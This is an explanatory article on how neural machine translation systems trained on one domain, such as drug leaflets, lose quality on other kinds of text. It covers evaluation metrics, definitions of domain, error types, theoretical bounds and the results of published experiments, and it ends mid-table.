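# Neural machine translation outside its training domain, and its use where errors are costly

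## How a translation system is trained on one kind of text

Neural machine translation translates text with a neural network trained on large collections of human translations. It has largely replaced earlier statistical methods, and people use it for film subtitles, patents and drug leaflets. How well a system translates each of these depends heavily on the texts it was trained on. Researchers call a kind of text a domain, and usually identify it by the collection it comes from. A narrow system is trained on a single specialist domain, either throughout or in the last stage of training.

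Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system to translate German into English using only medical text. When they gave it a sentence from outside that domain, "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"), it produced "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a pointer to a section 5.2. The German mentions neither pharmacokinetics (what the body does with a drug) nor renal impairment (poor kidney function). Because the English is impeccable, readers on a hospital ward might not notice the error, although it would be obviously out of place in a film subtitle.

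The empirical question is how far quality falls when a narrow system translates text unlike its training text, and why the wrong translations so often read well. The practical question is whether that loss of quality justifies limits on deploying these systems in hospitals, courts and public warnings, where somebody may act on a wrong translation.

### From sentence pairs to a translation

A neural translation system is trained on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their human translations. The medical corpus in Müller and colleagues' experiment held about 1.1 million pairs. For each German sentence, training adjusts the network's weights to make the human English translation more probable. A system trained from scratch learns its German and English only from these pairs.

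Before training, software cuts the words into subword units. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted for translation. It starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeats. Müller and colleagues ran 32,000 merges. Frequent words end up whole, while rare ones stay in pieces. In an example from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017), the German verb form "einkesselte" (closed in on) becomes ein, kes, sel and te. This lets a system accept words that never occurred in its training data.

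The network itself has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation from left to right, one unit at a time. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every unit in its vocabulary. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives the general form for a source sentence x and a translation y of J units:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_j\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1},\mathbf{x})$$

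Each unit of the translation depends on the source and on everything the decoder has produced so far. Müller and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model of the target language, conditioned on the source. If the source is unlike anything in training, its influence can become very weak, but the decoder can still continue from its own earlier words.

A translation system can't find the most probable translation by trying them all. Stahlberg notes that with a vocabulary of 32,000 units, there are more possible outputs of up to 20 units than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy search takes the most probable unit at every step and can't undo a bad choice. Beam search, the more common method, extends several partial translations at once (ten, in Müller and colleagues' experiments) and drops the least probable as it goes. It stops when the best candidate ends in a special end-of-sentence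 symbol, without checking the result against the source.

### What a phrase-based system has to do

Older phrase-based systems store pairs of short phrases extracted from a parallel corpus, assemble translations from them, and record which source words they have translated. Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) illustrate this record with a four-word sentence in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*. The record starts as (0, 0, 0, 0). Applying a phrase pair for the second and third words changes it to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the system can finish only at (1, 1, 1, 1). A standard neural decoder has no such record and finishes whenever it produces the end-of-sentence symbol. In one of their Chinese examples, a neural system translated the word for "close" twice and left out "be forced to".

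The German verb "einkesselte" was missing from the training data of both systems that Koehn and Knowles compared. The phrase-based system copied the word across, giving "police einkesselte him", which a reader can see is unfinished. The neural system wrote "police stabbed him", which is wrong but reads like a finished translation.

A phrase-based system can cover a source word and still translate it wrongly, or absorb it into a phrase pair that leaves it out. Koehn and Knowles estimated that, in news text, their phrase-based system dropped 2,274 of 64,379 source words (about 3.5%) and their neural system dropped 3,769 (5.9%). But the phrase-based system has to account for each part of the sentence somehow, which makes it much harder for it to produce a sentence about kidneys when the source doesn't mention them.

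### Three ways to get a narrow system

The simplest case is training from scratch on one corpus, as most of the classic experiments did. This method has also been used in practice. In 2017 the United Nations' intellectual property agency, WIPO, said its translation tool was trained exclusively on patent texts and credited that focus for the tool's quality. On the tool's current page, WIPO also offers it for scientific articles and other technical content, so its training may no longer be limited to patents.

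It takes fewer resources to fine-tune a general translation model, which means continuing its training on a smaller in-domain corpus. Koehn and Knowles described this method as popular in 2017, and it now needs very little hardware. *Dataset Collection and Fine-Tuning of NLLB for German–English Translation* (2026) reports fine-tuning NLLB-200, Meta's open model for some 200 languages, on 25,000 sentence pairs from books. This raised the model's BLEU score, a quality measure explained below, by 3.4 points using a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory. A known danger of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) warns that the gain on the new domain can come with a severe loss on the old one.

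The newest method is to fine-tune a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of general text that can translate among other tasks. In *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models small enough to run on a phone. They trained them on about 1.5 million Korean chat messages, which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had translated into English with the help of a 656-word slang dictionary. Their one-billion-parameter model then scored 29.8 BLEU on chat, against 26.8 for GPT-5.1, but stayed far behind on general text. However, GPT-5.1 was still slightly ahead on chat by a second score, which was based on translation errors and used GPT-5.1 as the judge.

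The quality of a fine-tuned translation system depends partly on the model it starts from. In 2024, *Domain-Specific Translation with Open-Source Large Language Models* found that a fine-tuned NLLB-200 with 3.3 billion parameters translated medical text better than fine-tuned LLMs with 7 to 8 billion. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) reported that fine-tuning greatly improved open LLMs on Swiss legal translation, but they still trailed the strongest commercial models, which were used without fine-tuning.

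### Why anyone builds one

*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes an entry in the field's annual translation contest, says machine translation has moved almost entirely to large language models. If a broad model is available and translates better, there needs to be a reason other than translation quality to use a system trained on one kind of text.

Terminology is the usual reason to train a translation system on one kind of text. A company or a court often wants one particular translation of a term, and a general model can produce good prose while choosing a different one. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) measured this with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of that year. It translated well overall but chose the required term only 43.5% of the time. Putting the term dictionary in the prompt lowered this to 37.1%. The model nearly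 always used a translation from the dictionary, but often not the one that fitted the context. Newer models may well do better, but fine-tuning is a natural way to address the problem, and the researchers used it.

Cost and speed are another reason to train a system on one kind of text. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (2026) describes small models that translate English subtitles into Taiwanese Chinese on the user's device, in about half a second per subtitle. The savings are less certain, because the researchers compared list prices of translation services and left out cheap LLM services, which might cost less.

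Confidentiality is a reason to run a translation model locally, because text that stays on an organisation's own machines can't leak from somebody else's server. WIPO advertises its tool partly on data security. Confidentiality also favours narrow systems, but mainly where the local hardware is too small for a good broad model.

For many languages, developers have no choice of training text because the only parallel text comes from one field, very often religion. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) counts Bible translations in over 2,000 languages and warns that their language is often old and formal. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) describes the same shortage in its work on Guinea-Bissau Creole. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026) relies mainly on a corpus of roughly 31,000 Bible verses and states that the result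 is not a general-purpose system. The position is similar for Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers, for which Müller and colleagues had 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly from law and government press releases. This lack of other text seems the strongest of the reasons for training on one kind, and it also leaves users with the fewest alternatives when the system fails.

### Measuring the result

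Human judges traditionally rate a translation's adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it conveys, and its fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language, whatever the source said. Müller and colleagues had the two rated separately. The annotator saw the source and the translation together when marking adequacy (as adequate, partially adequate or inadequate), but saw only the translation when rating fluency. The sample was 100 sentences per domain, with unlabelled human translations mixed in as a control, and the paper's main author did all the judging, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The pharmacokinetics sentence shows why both ratings are necessary, because it is perfectly fluent but conveys none of the source's meaning.

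Human judgement is slow and expensive, which is why most published results use automatic scores. BLEU, from 2002, compares the output with a human reference translation. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, it takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it. With p₁ to p₄ for the four shares, the score on a scale of 0 to 100 is

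$$\text{BLEU}=100\times \text{BP}\times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, and then it shrinks the score.

Suppose the reference is "Take two tablets with some water once a week", and two systems produce the following (ignoring capitals and punctuation).

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
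| Each week, swallow two pills with a little water | 5/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 |
| Take two tablets with some water once a day | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 86 |

All three sentences have nine words, so the brevity penalty does not affect the scores. The paraphrase is correct but scores zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Many evaluations replace the zeros with small positive numbers, and with the smoothing that Müller and colleagues used, the paraphrase would score about 7. The other output gets one word wrong, and a patient who followed it would take seven times the prescribed dose.

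BLEU was designed to score whole test sets, where such accidents partly even out, rather than single sentences. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 with human ratings on Chinese–English text, but that figure compares average scores for only five translators, two of them human. It shows that BLEU can rank systems, but not that it can find a sentence with a dangerous error. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) changed one system's score by up to 1.8 points by changing only how software split the text into words, and by about 3 points by adding a second reference. Systems can be compared safely when their scores come from the same test set in the same paper.

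COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is designed to compare meaning directly. It passes the source, the output and the reference through a multilingual language model, which turns each into a vector. In the standard version, a further network learns to predict the score a human gave from the products and differences of those vectors. Another version learns from pairs of translations which one people preferred. On English–German pairs, this ranking version agreed with the human preference about 71% of the time, against 62% for BLEU (converting from the correlations in the paper). *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) also describes a version that needs no reference. Predicting quality without a reference is called quality estimation, and it is the only kind of automatic score available when a system is in use and nobody has already translated the text. But COMET is itself a trained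 model, and it can be less reliable outside its own training domain.

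## What a domain is and how text falls outside it

Translation researchers usually identify a domain by the corpus its text comes from. Koehn and Knowles add that corpora may differ in topic, genre, style or formality. This definition works well for experiments, but it is much less helpful to a hospital that wants to use a system trained on drug leaflets to translate doctors' notes, since people call both kinds of text "medical".

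### Three definitions and some hard cases

The case for defining a domain by its source is mainly practical. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, prefers this definition because a dataset's source is observable, so other researchers can repeat an experiment with the same division of texts. Topic labels such as "medical" are vaguer, covering datasets that range from clinical reports to public health texts.

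*Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* points out that people can paste anything into an online translator, so the source of a new text is often unknown. A corpus's domain label may also fit some of its sentences poorly, and the text under a label can change over time. News translation systems from 2019, for example, did not perform optimally on 2020 news, which was full of coverage of the coronavirus.

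van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, avoided the word "domain" and separated two properties of the text itself. Topic is the general subject, such as politics or health. Genre covers the properties that don't depend on the subject, such as function and style. To see which matters more, they collected Arabic news articles together with readers' comments on the same articles, so that the topics matched across the two genres. They trained a phrase-based system on equal amounts of each genre and translated both into English. Articles scored 19.9 BLEU and comments 16.0, a gap of 3.9 points, while the five topics differed by only 0.6 points on average.

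That average obscures a difference among the comments, where health scored 17.7 and politics 13.6. This gap is about as large as the one between genres. A quarter of the unknown words in the political texts were dialect forms, often the Egyptian future tense, because some of the articles covered elections in Egypt. So topic and genre are hard to separate even in a dataset that researchers built for that purpose. *Defining Boundaries* (2024) also cites an objection by the researcher Barbara Plank that topic and genre leave out other factors that matter, such as sentence type.

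Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, tried to identify domains without labels. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five corpora: film subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, EU law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and interface texts. They ran each sentence through BERT, an early language model, averaged the vectors it computed for the words, and sorted the averages into five clusters. To check the result, they named each cluster after the corpus that supplied most of its sentences. About 88% of the sentences were in a cluster named after their own corpus. With word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, the figure was 54%.

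Some of the remaining 12% look like mistakes in the labels. The table below applies the three definitions to four sentences from the experiment and to a doctor's note. The entries in the topic and genre column are judgements based on the wording. The clustering entry for the doctor's note is a guess, because nobody ran one through the clustering.

| Text | By source corpus | By topic and genre | By cluster |
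|---|---|---|---|
| "Viruses and virus-like organisms" | EU law | Biology, in a legal list | Medical |
| "The marketing authorisation was renewed on 22 May 2002 and 22 May 2007" | Medical | Drug regulation, in official prose | Law |
| "R65: Harmful: may cause lung damage if swallowed" | Software | Health, in a safety warning | Medical |
| "Automatic Red-Eye Removal" | Software | Photography, in a menu item | Medical |
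| A doctor's note on a patient | Outside the leaflet corpus | Medicine, in a clinical note | Probably medical |

In the first three rows, the cluster seems a better guide than the corpus label to the vocabulary a translator needs. The red-eye sentence is plainly an error. The 88% score doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts every mismatch between cluster and corpus label as a mistake.

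Short sentences caused much of the disagreement. The sentences placed in another corpus's cluster averaged 11.6 words or word pieces, against 20.5 overall. Some, such as "At the end we say good bye" from the software texts, have no recognisable domain. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) argues that domain isn't a feature of individual sentences, since many are entirely neutral. A system can therefore translate a good part of a document correctly even when the document as a whole is out-of-domain.

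The doctor's note is the hardest case for clustering. If the only other options are law, software, subtitles and the Koran, a clinical note will almost certainly be grouped with medical text, but a system trained on leaflets may still translate it badly. More clusters might separate notes from leaflets, but someone has to choose how many. Aharoni and Goldberg use medicine to show how vague the usual labels are. People call both a biomedical research paper and a conversation between doctor and patient "medical text", although they differ greatly in topic and formality.

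The distinction between topic and genre seems the most useful of the three for deployment, because a hospital can apply it before translating anything. It divides one professional field into several domains. A leaflet addresses any patient in full, approved sentences, whereas a doctor's note is about one patient and is often full of abbreviations, so a good score on leaflets is weak evidence that a system will translate notes well. Most published experiments still define domains by source corpus, and readers have to interpret their results by that definition.

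### New sentences and new translations

Text can fall outside a domain in two ways, which call for different remedies. Let x be a sentence in the original language and y a translation of it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes a dataset by the probability of each pair, and splits that probability into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

Here p(x) is how often the sentence occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely y is as its correct translation. (The similar formula in the previous section described what a trained system computes. This one describes the texts and what human translators make of them.)

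A change in p(x) alone is called covariate shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a system that learns from news articles and then has to translate social media comments. Informal sentences become much more common, but the correct translation of each sentence stays the same. A person who knows both languages well would be able to translate the comments without instruction.

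A change in p(y|x), often called concept shift, means that the same words need a different translation. Carpuat's *Domain Adaptation in Machine Translation* gives the example of the French word "rapport". A translation lexicon from the system's old domain gives "report" a probability of 0.8, and "ratio" isn't listed. In a medical text, "le rapport cholestérol total / hdlc" is the ratio of total cholesterol to one of its components, so "report" would be wrong.

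Which kind of shift this is depends on whether we consider the single word or the whole sentence. p(y|x) has changed for the word but not for the sentence, because anyone who sees that the sentence is about cholesterol will choose "ratio". The sentence just never came up in the old domain. A system that uses context well can therefore turn some concept shift into the easier kind.

Other sentences remain ambiguous however well the system reads them. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A German translation would need a different verb for each ("läuft" and "verläuft"). *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* notes that two customers may send the same sentence and want different terms in the translation. More general training can't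 resolve these cases, because the system needs information from outside the sentence, such as the rest of the document or the customer's glossary.

### Four ways to get a word wrong

Irvine, Morgan and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains*, studied the errors a phrase-based system makes on text from outside its training domain. They trained a system on 8.1 million French–English sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament and gave it the heading "mode et voie(s) d'administration" from a medical document. The human translation is "method and route(s) of administration", but the system produced "fashion and voie(s) of directors", which contains three of the four types of error in their taxonomy.

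- **SEEN:** the word never occurred in the training data. This was true of "voie(s)", so the system copied it into the English.
- **SENSE:** the word occurred, but never with the translation it needs here. The parliamentary data contained "mode" but never paired it with "method".
- **SCORE:** the right translation was available, but a wrong one ranked higher. The data did pair the French "administration" with the English "administration", and "directors" still got the higher probability.
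- **SEARCH:** the right translation would have ranked highest, but beam search dropped it along the way. Nothing in the heading illustrates this.

"Sense" here is broader than in a dictionary and means any particular English translation of a French word, with each inflected form counted separately. The French plural "jonctions" was translated only as "junction" in the parliamentary data, so a scientific text that required "junctions" produced a SENSE error. Some SENSE errors are much less serious than writing "fashion" for "method".

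To count the errors, the researchers linked each French word to its counterpart in the human translation and checked whether the system had produced exactly that English word. The test is harsh because a good synonym counts as wrong. Even on parliamentary text, the system got only 67.6% of the links right. Its results in four new domains, as percentages of all links, were as follows.

| New domain | Correct | SEEN | SENSE | SCORE |
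|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 57.4 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 25.8 |
| Medical | 56.0 | 9.3 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Science | 56.2 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 20.0 |
| Subtitles | 55.8 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 25.1 |

The table has no column for SEARCH because a separate test had nearly ruled it out. Widening the beam from 10 candidates to 200 gained about one BLEU point in each domain, and widening it further gained nothing.

SCORE errors are the largest group in every row, but they were also the largest on parliamentary text. Irvine and colleagues attribute most of the loss outside news to SEEN and SENSE errors, and a second experiment supports this. They added to the parliamentary system only those medical phrase pairs that gave a known French word a new translation. This enlarged its store of phrases by just 0.15% but raised its BLEU score on medical text from 28.7 to 30.6. Adding only the phrase pairs with unknown words raised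 the score to 31.0.

Adding the full medical corpus to the training data cut SEEN errors from 9.3% to 4.0%, but SCORE errors rose slightly, from 18.6% to 19.6%. Even when "method" is available as a translation of "mode", the system can still score "fashion" higher. For news, adding in-domain data raised the share of correct links only from 57.4% to 57.8%. The ten-point gap between news and parliamentary text must therefore be mostly due to something other than missing news vocabulary, perhaps freer human translations.

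These numbers probably understate the problem for an unadapted system, because Irvine and colleagues gave their system an English language model from each new domain and a few thousand translated sentences for tuning.

### What carries over to neural systems

The experiments covered only phrase-based translation from French into English, so applying the taxonomy to neural systems takes some inference.

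Neural systems still make SEEN errors, which involve words missing from the training data, but the errors take a different form. Koehn and Knowles found that their neural system translated such words somewhat more accurately than their phrase-based one. But where a phrase-based system leaves a word like "voie(s)" untranslated, a neural system is more likely to build some English word from subword units, as when "einkesselte" was translated as "stabbed".

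The line between SENSE and SCORE largely disappears in neural systems. A phrase-based system can't produce a translation that is missing from its store. A neural decoder gives every unit in its vocabulary some probability, so "method" is always possible, but very improbable if training never paired it with "mode". Checking whether the right pairing occurred in the training data still indicates whether more data would help, but inside the system both errors are cases of the right word having too low a probability.

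SEARCH errors change the most. Koehn and Knowles found that widening a neural system's beam improved its translations only up to a point and then made them worse. The more probable sentence was often the worse translation, so the system's main fault is in how it scores translations, rather than in overlooking good ones.

The taxonomy also has a gap, because it covers only errors in the choice of individual words and is based on the assumption that each wrong word is an attempt to translate something. In the pharmacokinetics sentence from Müller and colleagues' medical system, none of the English words is even a poor translation of a German one. None of the four categories describes this kind of failure well, though it is arguably the most dangerous.

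### Can theory bound the loss?

A hospital would like to know how large the loss will be before anyone relies on a translation. The best-known theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that give one of two answers, such as a spam filter that learns from one person's email and then sorts another's. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them, which corresponds to p(x) and p(y|x) above. With S for the training domain, T for the new one and h for the classifier, the bound is

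$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

The left side is the error rate in the new domain. The first term on the right is the error rate in the training domain, which is easy to measure.

The second term is half the divergence between the two distributions of inputs, D_S and D_T. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the inputs in S and some share of the inputs in T. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair in H.

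The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, meaning the lowest sum of the error rates in S and T that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, so training in S can't be expected to produce one that works in T.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h\*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds their rate in the training domain by at most half the divergence. In the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

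One can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell sentences of the two domains apart and measuring its error rate e. The estimate, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* calls the proxy A-distance, is 2(1 − 2e). If the classifier only guesses, e is 0.5 and the distance is zero. If it separates drug leaflets from film subtitles with a 5% error rate, which is plausible given how well BERT's vectors separated such texts without any labels, the distance is 1.8. The formula then allows an error rate in the new domain as high as 90% plus the other two terms, so it guarantees very little.

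The theorem doesn't apply directly to a real translation system, because it assumes there are only two possible answers, and a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. Calculating λ also requires correct answers from the new domain, which here means human translations, and anyone who has those can use them to test the system instead.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that for neural networks the divergence is intractable to compute, and that approximations come out too low to give a valid upper bound. They tested four more tractable bounds on two image tasks, digits and X-rays. All four exceeded 1, an error rate of over 100%, and so were uninformative. Using part of the training data to tighten the calculation made some of them informative, but only under the assumption that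 every input possible in the new domain is also possible in the training domain. Narrow translation systems are a problem because that assumption fails or nearly fails for them.

λ can be large even when the two domains look alike. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points on a line. The training points sit at odd multiples of a tiny distance and all have the label 0. The new points sit at the even multiples in between and all have the label 1. No point changes its label, so p(y|x) is the same in both domains, and the two sets of points are almost indistinguishable to the simple classifiers in the example, which divide the line at one threshold. Yet the classifier that is perfect on the training points gets nearly every new point wrong. Real language is less extreme than this, but the example shows that similar inputs and unchanged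 labels don't guarantee that a classifier will work in a new domain.

Divergence measures guarantee nothing about performance, and the evidence is mixed on whether they give useful warning of a drop. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures over 130 pairings of training and test domains, on the tasks of labelling parts of speech, finding names and judging sentiment. It found even the traditional measures reliable indicators of how far performance dropped. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) covered seven tasks and got much weaker results on most of them. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between divergence and one measure of the drop ranged from slightly below zero to 0.53. Neither study included translation. High divergence is a good reason to be suspicious of a system, but a system isn't shown to be safe just because divergence is low. A hospital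 that wants to know how its leaflet system handles doctors' notes will need people to translate some notes, so that it can compare their translations with the system's.

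## How far quality falls outside the training domain

Five German–English corpora already include the human translations that such a test needs. They are the same ones used in the clustering experiment: drug-agency documents, EU law, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Between 2017 and 2020, three groups each trained a system on one corpus and tested it on all five, and later studies of the problem usually start from their results.

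### Neural and phrase-based systems in 2017

Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a phrase-based system on each of the five corpora, and another pair on all five combined. The corpora ranged from about 338,000 sentence pairs of software text to 13.9 million of subtitles. The neural systems were recurrent networks, then the standard design, which read a sentence one unit at a time. Each cell below gives the neural system's BLEU score, then the phrase-based system's.

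| Test text | Trained on law | On medical | On software | On Koran | On subtitles | On all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| Medical | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 | 45.1 / 42.2 |
| Software | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 | 35.3 / 44.7 |
| Koran | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 17.9 |
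| Subtitles | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 | 26.4 / 20.8 |

The medical neural system scored 39.4 on medical text and 3.9 on law. Its phrase-based counterpart also dropped sharply, but by less, from 43.5 to 10.2. On in-domain text the two methods were about equal, averaging 30.9 (neural) and 31.7 (phrase-based). On out-of-domain text the phrase-based systems scored higher in 17 of 20 cases and averaged 6.8, against 3.9 for the neural ones. The neural method was therefore weaker specifically on text unlike its training data, although phrase-based translations averaging 6.8 are hardly usable either.

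### The same test with Transformers

Researchers soon replaced recurrent networks with the Transformer, a design that relates every unit of a sentence directly to every other. To check whether this had solved the problem, Müller and colleagues trained a Transformer and a phrase-based system on the medical corpus and tested both on 2,000 sentence pairs from each domain. As a control, they also trained both kinds of system on all five domains together.

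| Test text | Neural, medical only | Phrase-based, medical only | Neural, all domains | Phrase-based, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 61.5 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 53.2 |
| Law | 25.3 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 58.3 |
| Software | 17.1 | 21.4 | 44.7 | 31.9 |
| Subtitles | 3.4 | 4.7 | 18.5 | 14.9 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| Average without medical | 11.7 | 11.8 | 35.4 | 30.1 |

Outside their domain, the two medical systems have nearly the same average score, 11.7 for the Transformer and 11.8 for the phrase-based system. Müller and colleagues concluded that phrase-based translation no longer seems more robust, contrary to what many researchers believed after 2017. The averages support that conclusion, but they are close only because the Transformer is 5.5 points ahead on the law test set. It is behind on the other three test sets, where it averages 7.2 against 9.2 for the phrase-based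 system.

Some of the rise in the medical neural system's score on law, from 3.9 to 25.3, must come from differences in the data rather than from the Transformer. The phrase-based score also nearly doubled, from 10.2 to 19.8, although both groups built their phrase-based systems with the same software, Moses. Müller and colleagues used different test sets and caution against comparing the two papers' scores directly. The change in the gap between the two methods is better evidence of progress, because both methods were tested on the same sentences in each paper. On law, the neural system went from 6.3 points behind the phrase-based system to 5.5 ahead.

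### Test sentences that were also in the training data

Aharoni and Goldberg found a flaw in both experiments. Many of the test sentences also occurred in the training data. In Koehn and Knowles's data this was true of 29% of the medical test sentences, 32% of the legal ones and 51% of the software ones. In Müller and colleagues' data the figures were 31%, 48% and 52%, and for the Koran 97%. (These counts compare only the English side.)

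Koehn and Knowles kept their test sentences out of training, but official documents and software texts repeat sentences, so removing one copy leaves its duplicates in the training data. A network that has memorised a sentence can then reproduce the reference translation, which raises the in-domain score. A system trained on medical texts gains little or nothing from this on subtitles or the Koran, because drug documents don't contain those sentences. The overlap can therefore make the fall from in-domain to out-of-domain scores look larger than it is.

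The development sets, which researchers use to decide when to stop training, had the same flaw. In the 2017 data, 99% of the development sentences for the software domain were also in the training corpus. Aharoni and Goldberg point out that this favours the version of a system that has memorised the most.

It is hard to say how much the overlap inflated the scores. As a rough upper limit, if Müller and colleagues' medical Transformer had reproduced the repeated 31% of sentences perfectly, and BLEU were a simple average over sentences, the remaining sentences would need to score only about 45 for the total to reach 61.5. The real effect was probably much smaller. The control systems were trained and tested without the overlap, and the all-domain Transformer still scored 61.4 on medical text. The phrase-based control scored 5.2 points less than the medical-only system, but either the missing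 overlap or the other domains in its training data could explain that.

There is also a case for keeping some overlap between the training and test data. A company that translates drug leaflets will meet the same standard sentences in the next leaflet, so a test without them would underestimate how well its system does. But the overlap is clearly a fault when the test is meant to measure what a system has learned about translating new sentences.

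### The loss with a clean split

Aharoni and Goldberg made a new split with no overlap and allowed only one translation of each sentence. This shrank the Koran corpus from 533,128 sentence pairs to 17,982 and the medical corpus from 1.1 million to 248,099. They capped the subtitles at 500,000 pairs. Then they trained one Transformer on each domain and another on all five.

The table gives their BLEU scores. The percentage in brackets is a retention ratio, which compares a narrow system with the all-domain system on the same test text:

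$$R_{A\to B}=\frac{\text{BLEU on }B\text{ of the system trained on }A}{\text{BLEU on }B\text{ of the system trained on all domains}}$$

For the medical system on law, this is 18.3/57.2, or about a third.

| Trained on | Medical | Law | Software | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56.5 (106%) | 18.3 (32%) | 11.4 (27%) | 1.9 (9%) | 4.3 (16%) |
| Law | 21.7 (41%) | 59.0 (103%) | 13.1 (31%) | 2.7 (13%) | 5.4 (20%) |
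| Software | 14.9 (28%) | 9.6 (17%) | 43.0 (102%) | 2.8 (13%) | 8.6 (31%) |
| Koran | 0.1 (<1%) | 0.2 (<1%) | 0.2 (<1%) | 15.9 (76%) | 0.5 (2%) |
| Subtitles | 7.9 (15%) | 5.5 (10%) | 8.5 (20%) | 6.4 (31%) | 27.3 (99%) |
| All five | 53.3 | 57.2 | 42.1 | 20.9 | 27.6 |

The medical system scores 56.5 on medical text and averages 9.0 elsewhere, so the overlap can't have been the main cause of the drop. No system trained on one domain scores more than 41% as high on another domain as the system trained on all domains.

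The all-domain row is needed because a low score might only mean that the test text is hard to translate. The all-domain system has the same design as the medical system, and it scores 57.2 on the same legal sentences, which is higher than its own score on medical text. The difficulty of the legal text therefore doesn't explain the medical system's low score, and the 39-point gap between the two systems must come from their training data.

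The medical system scores 52 points lower on subtitles than on medical text, but only about 23 of those points are due to narrow training. The other 29 reflect the test text, since even the all-domain system reaches only 27.6 on subtitles. This may be because subtitlers translate loosely, so a good translation often differs from theirs. Comparing raw in-domain and out-of-domain scores therefore exaggerates the loss on subtitles and the Koran, and the retention ratio corrects for this.

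The all-domain system also had about six times as much training data as the medical one, but this can't explain most of its advantage. The law system learned from nearly twice as many sentence pairs as the medical system, yet it scores 21.7 on medical text where the medical system scores 56.5. The Koran system had only 18,000 pairs and does poorly even on the Koran, so its near-zero scores elsewhere are probably due as much to the tiny corpus as to the religious text.

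The all-domain system scores 3.2 points lower than the medical specialist on medical text, but between 19 and 39 points higher on each of the other four domains. It therefore seems the better choice unless an organisation is very sure what text its users will paste in.

The same ratio can be calculated for the medical systems in the two earlier experiments, using each group's own all-domain systems.

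| Test text | 2017, neural | 2017, phrase-based | 2019, neural | 2019, phrase-based | 2020, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
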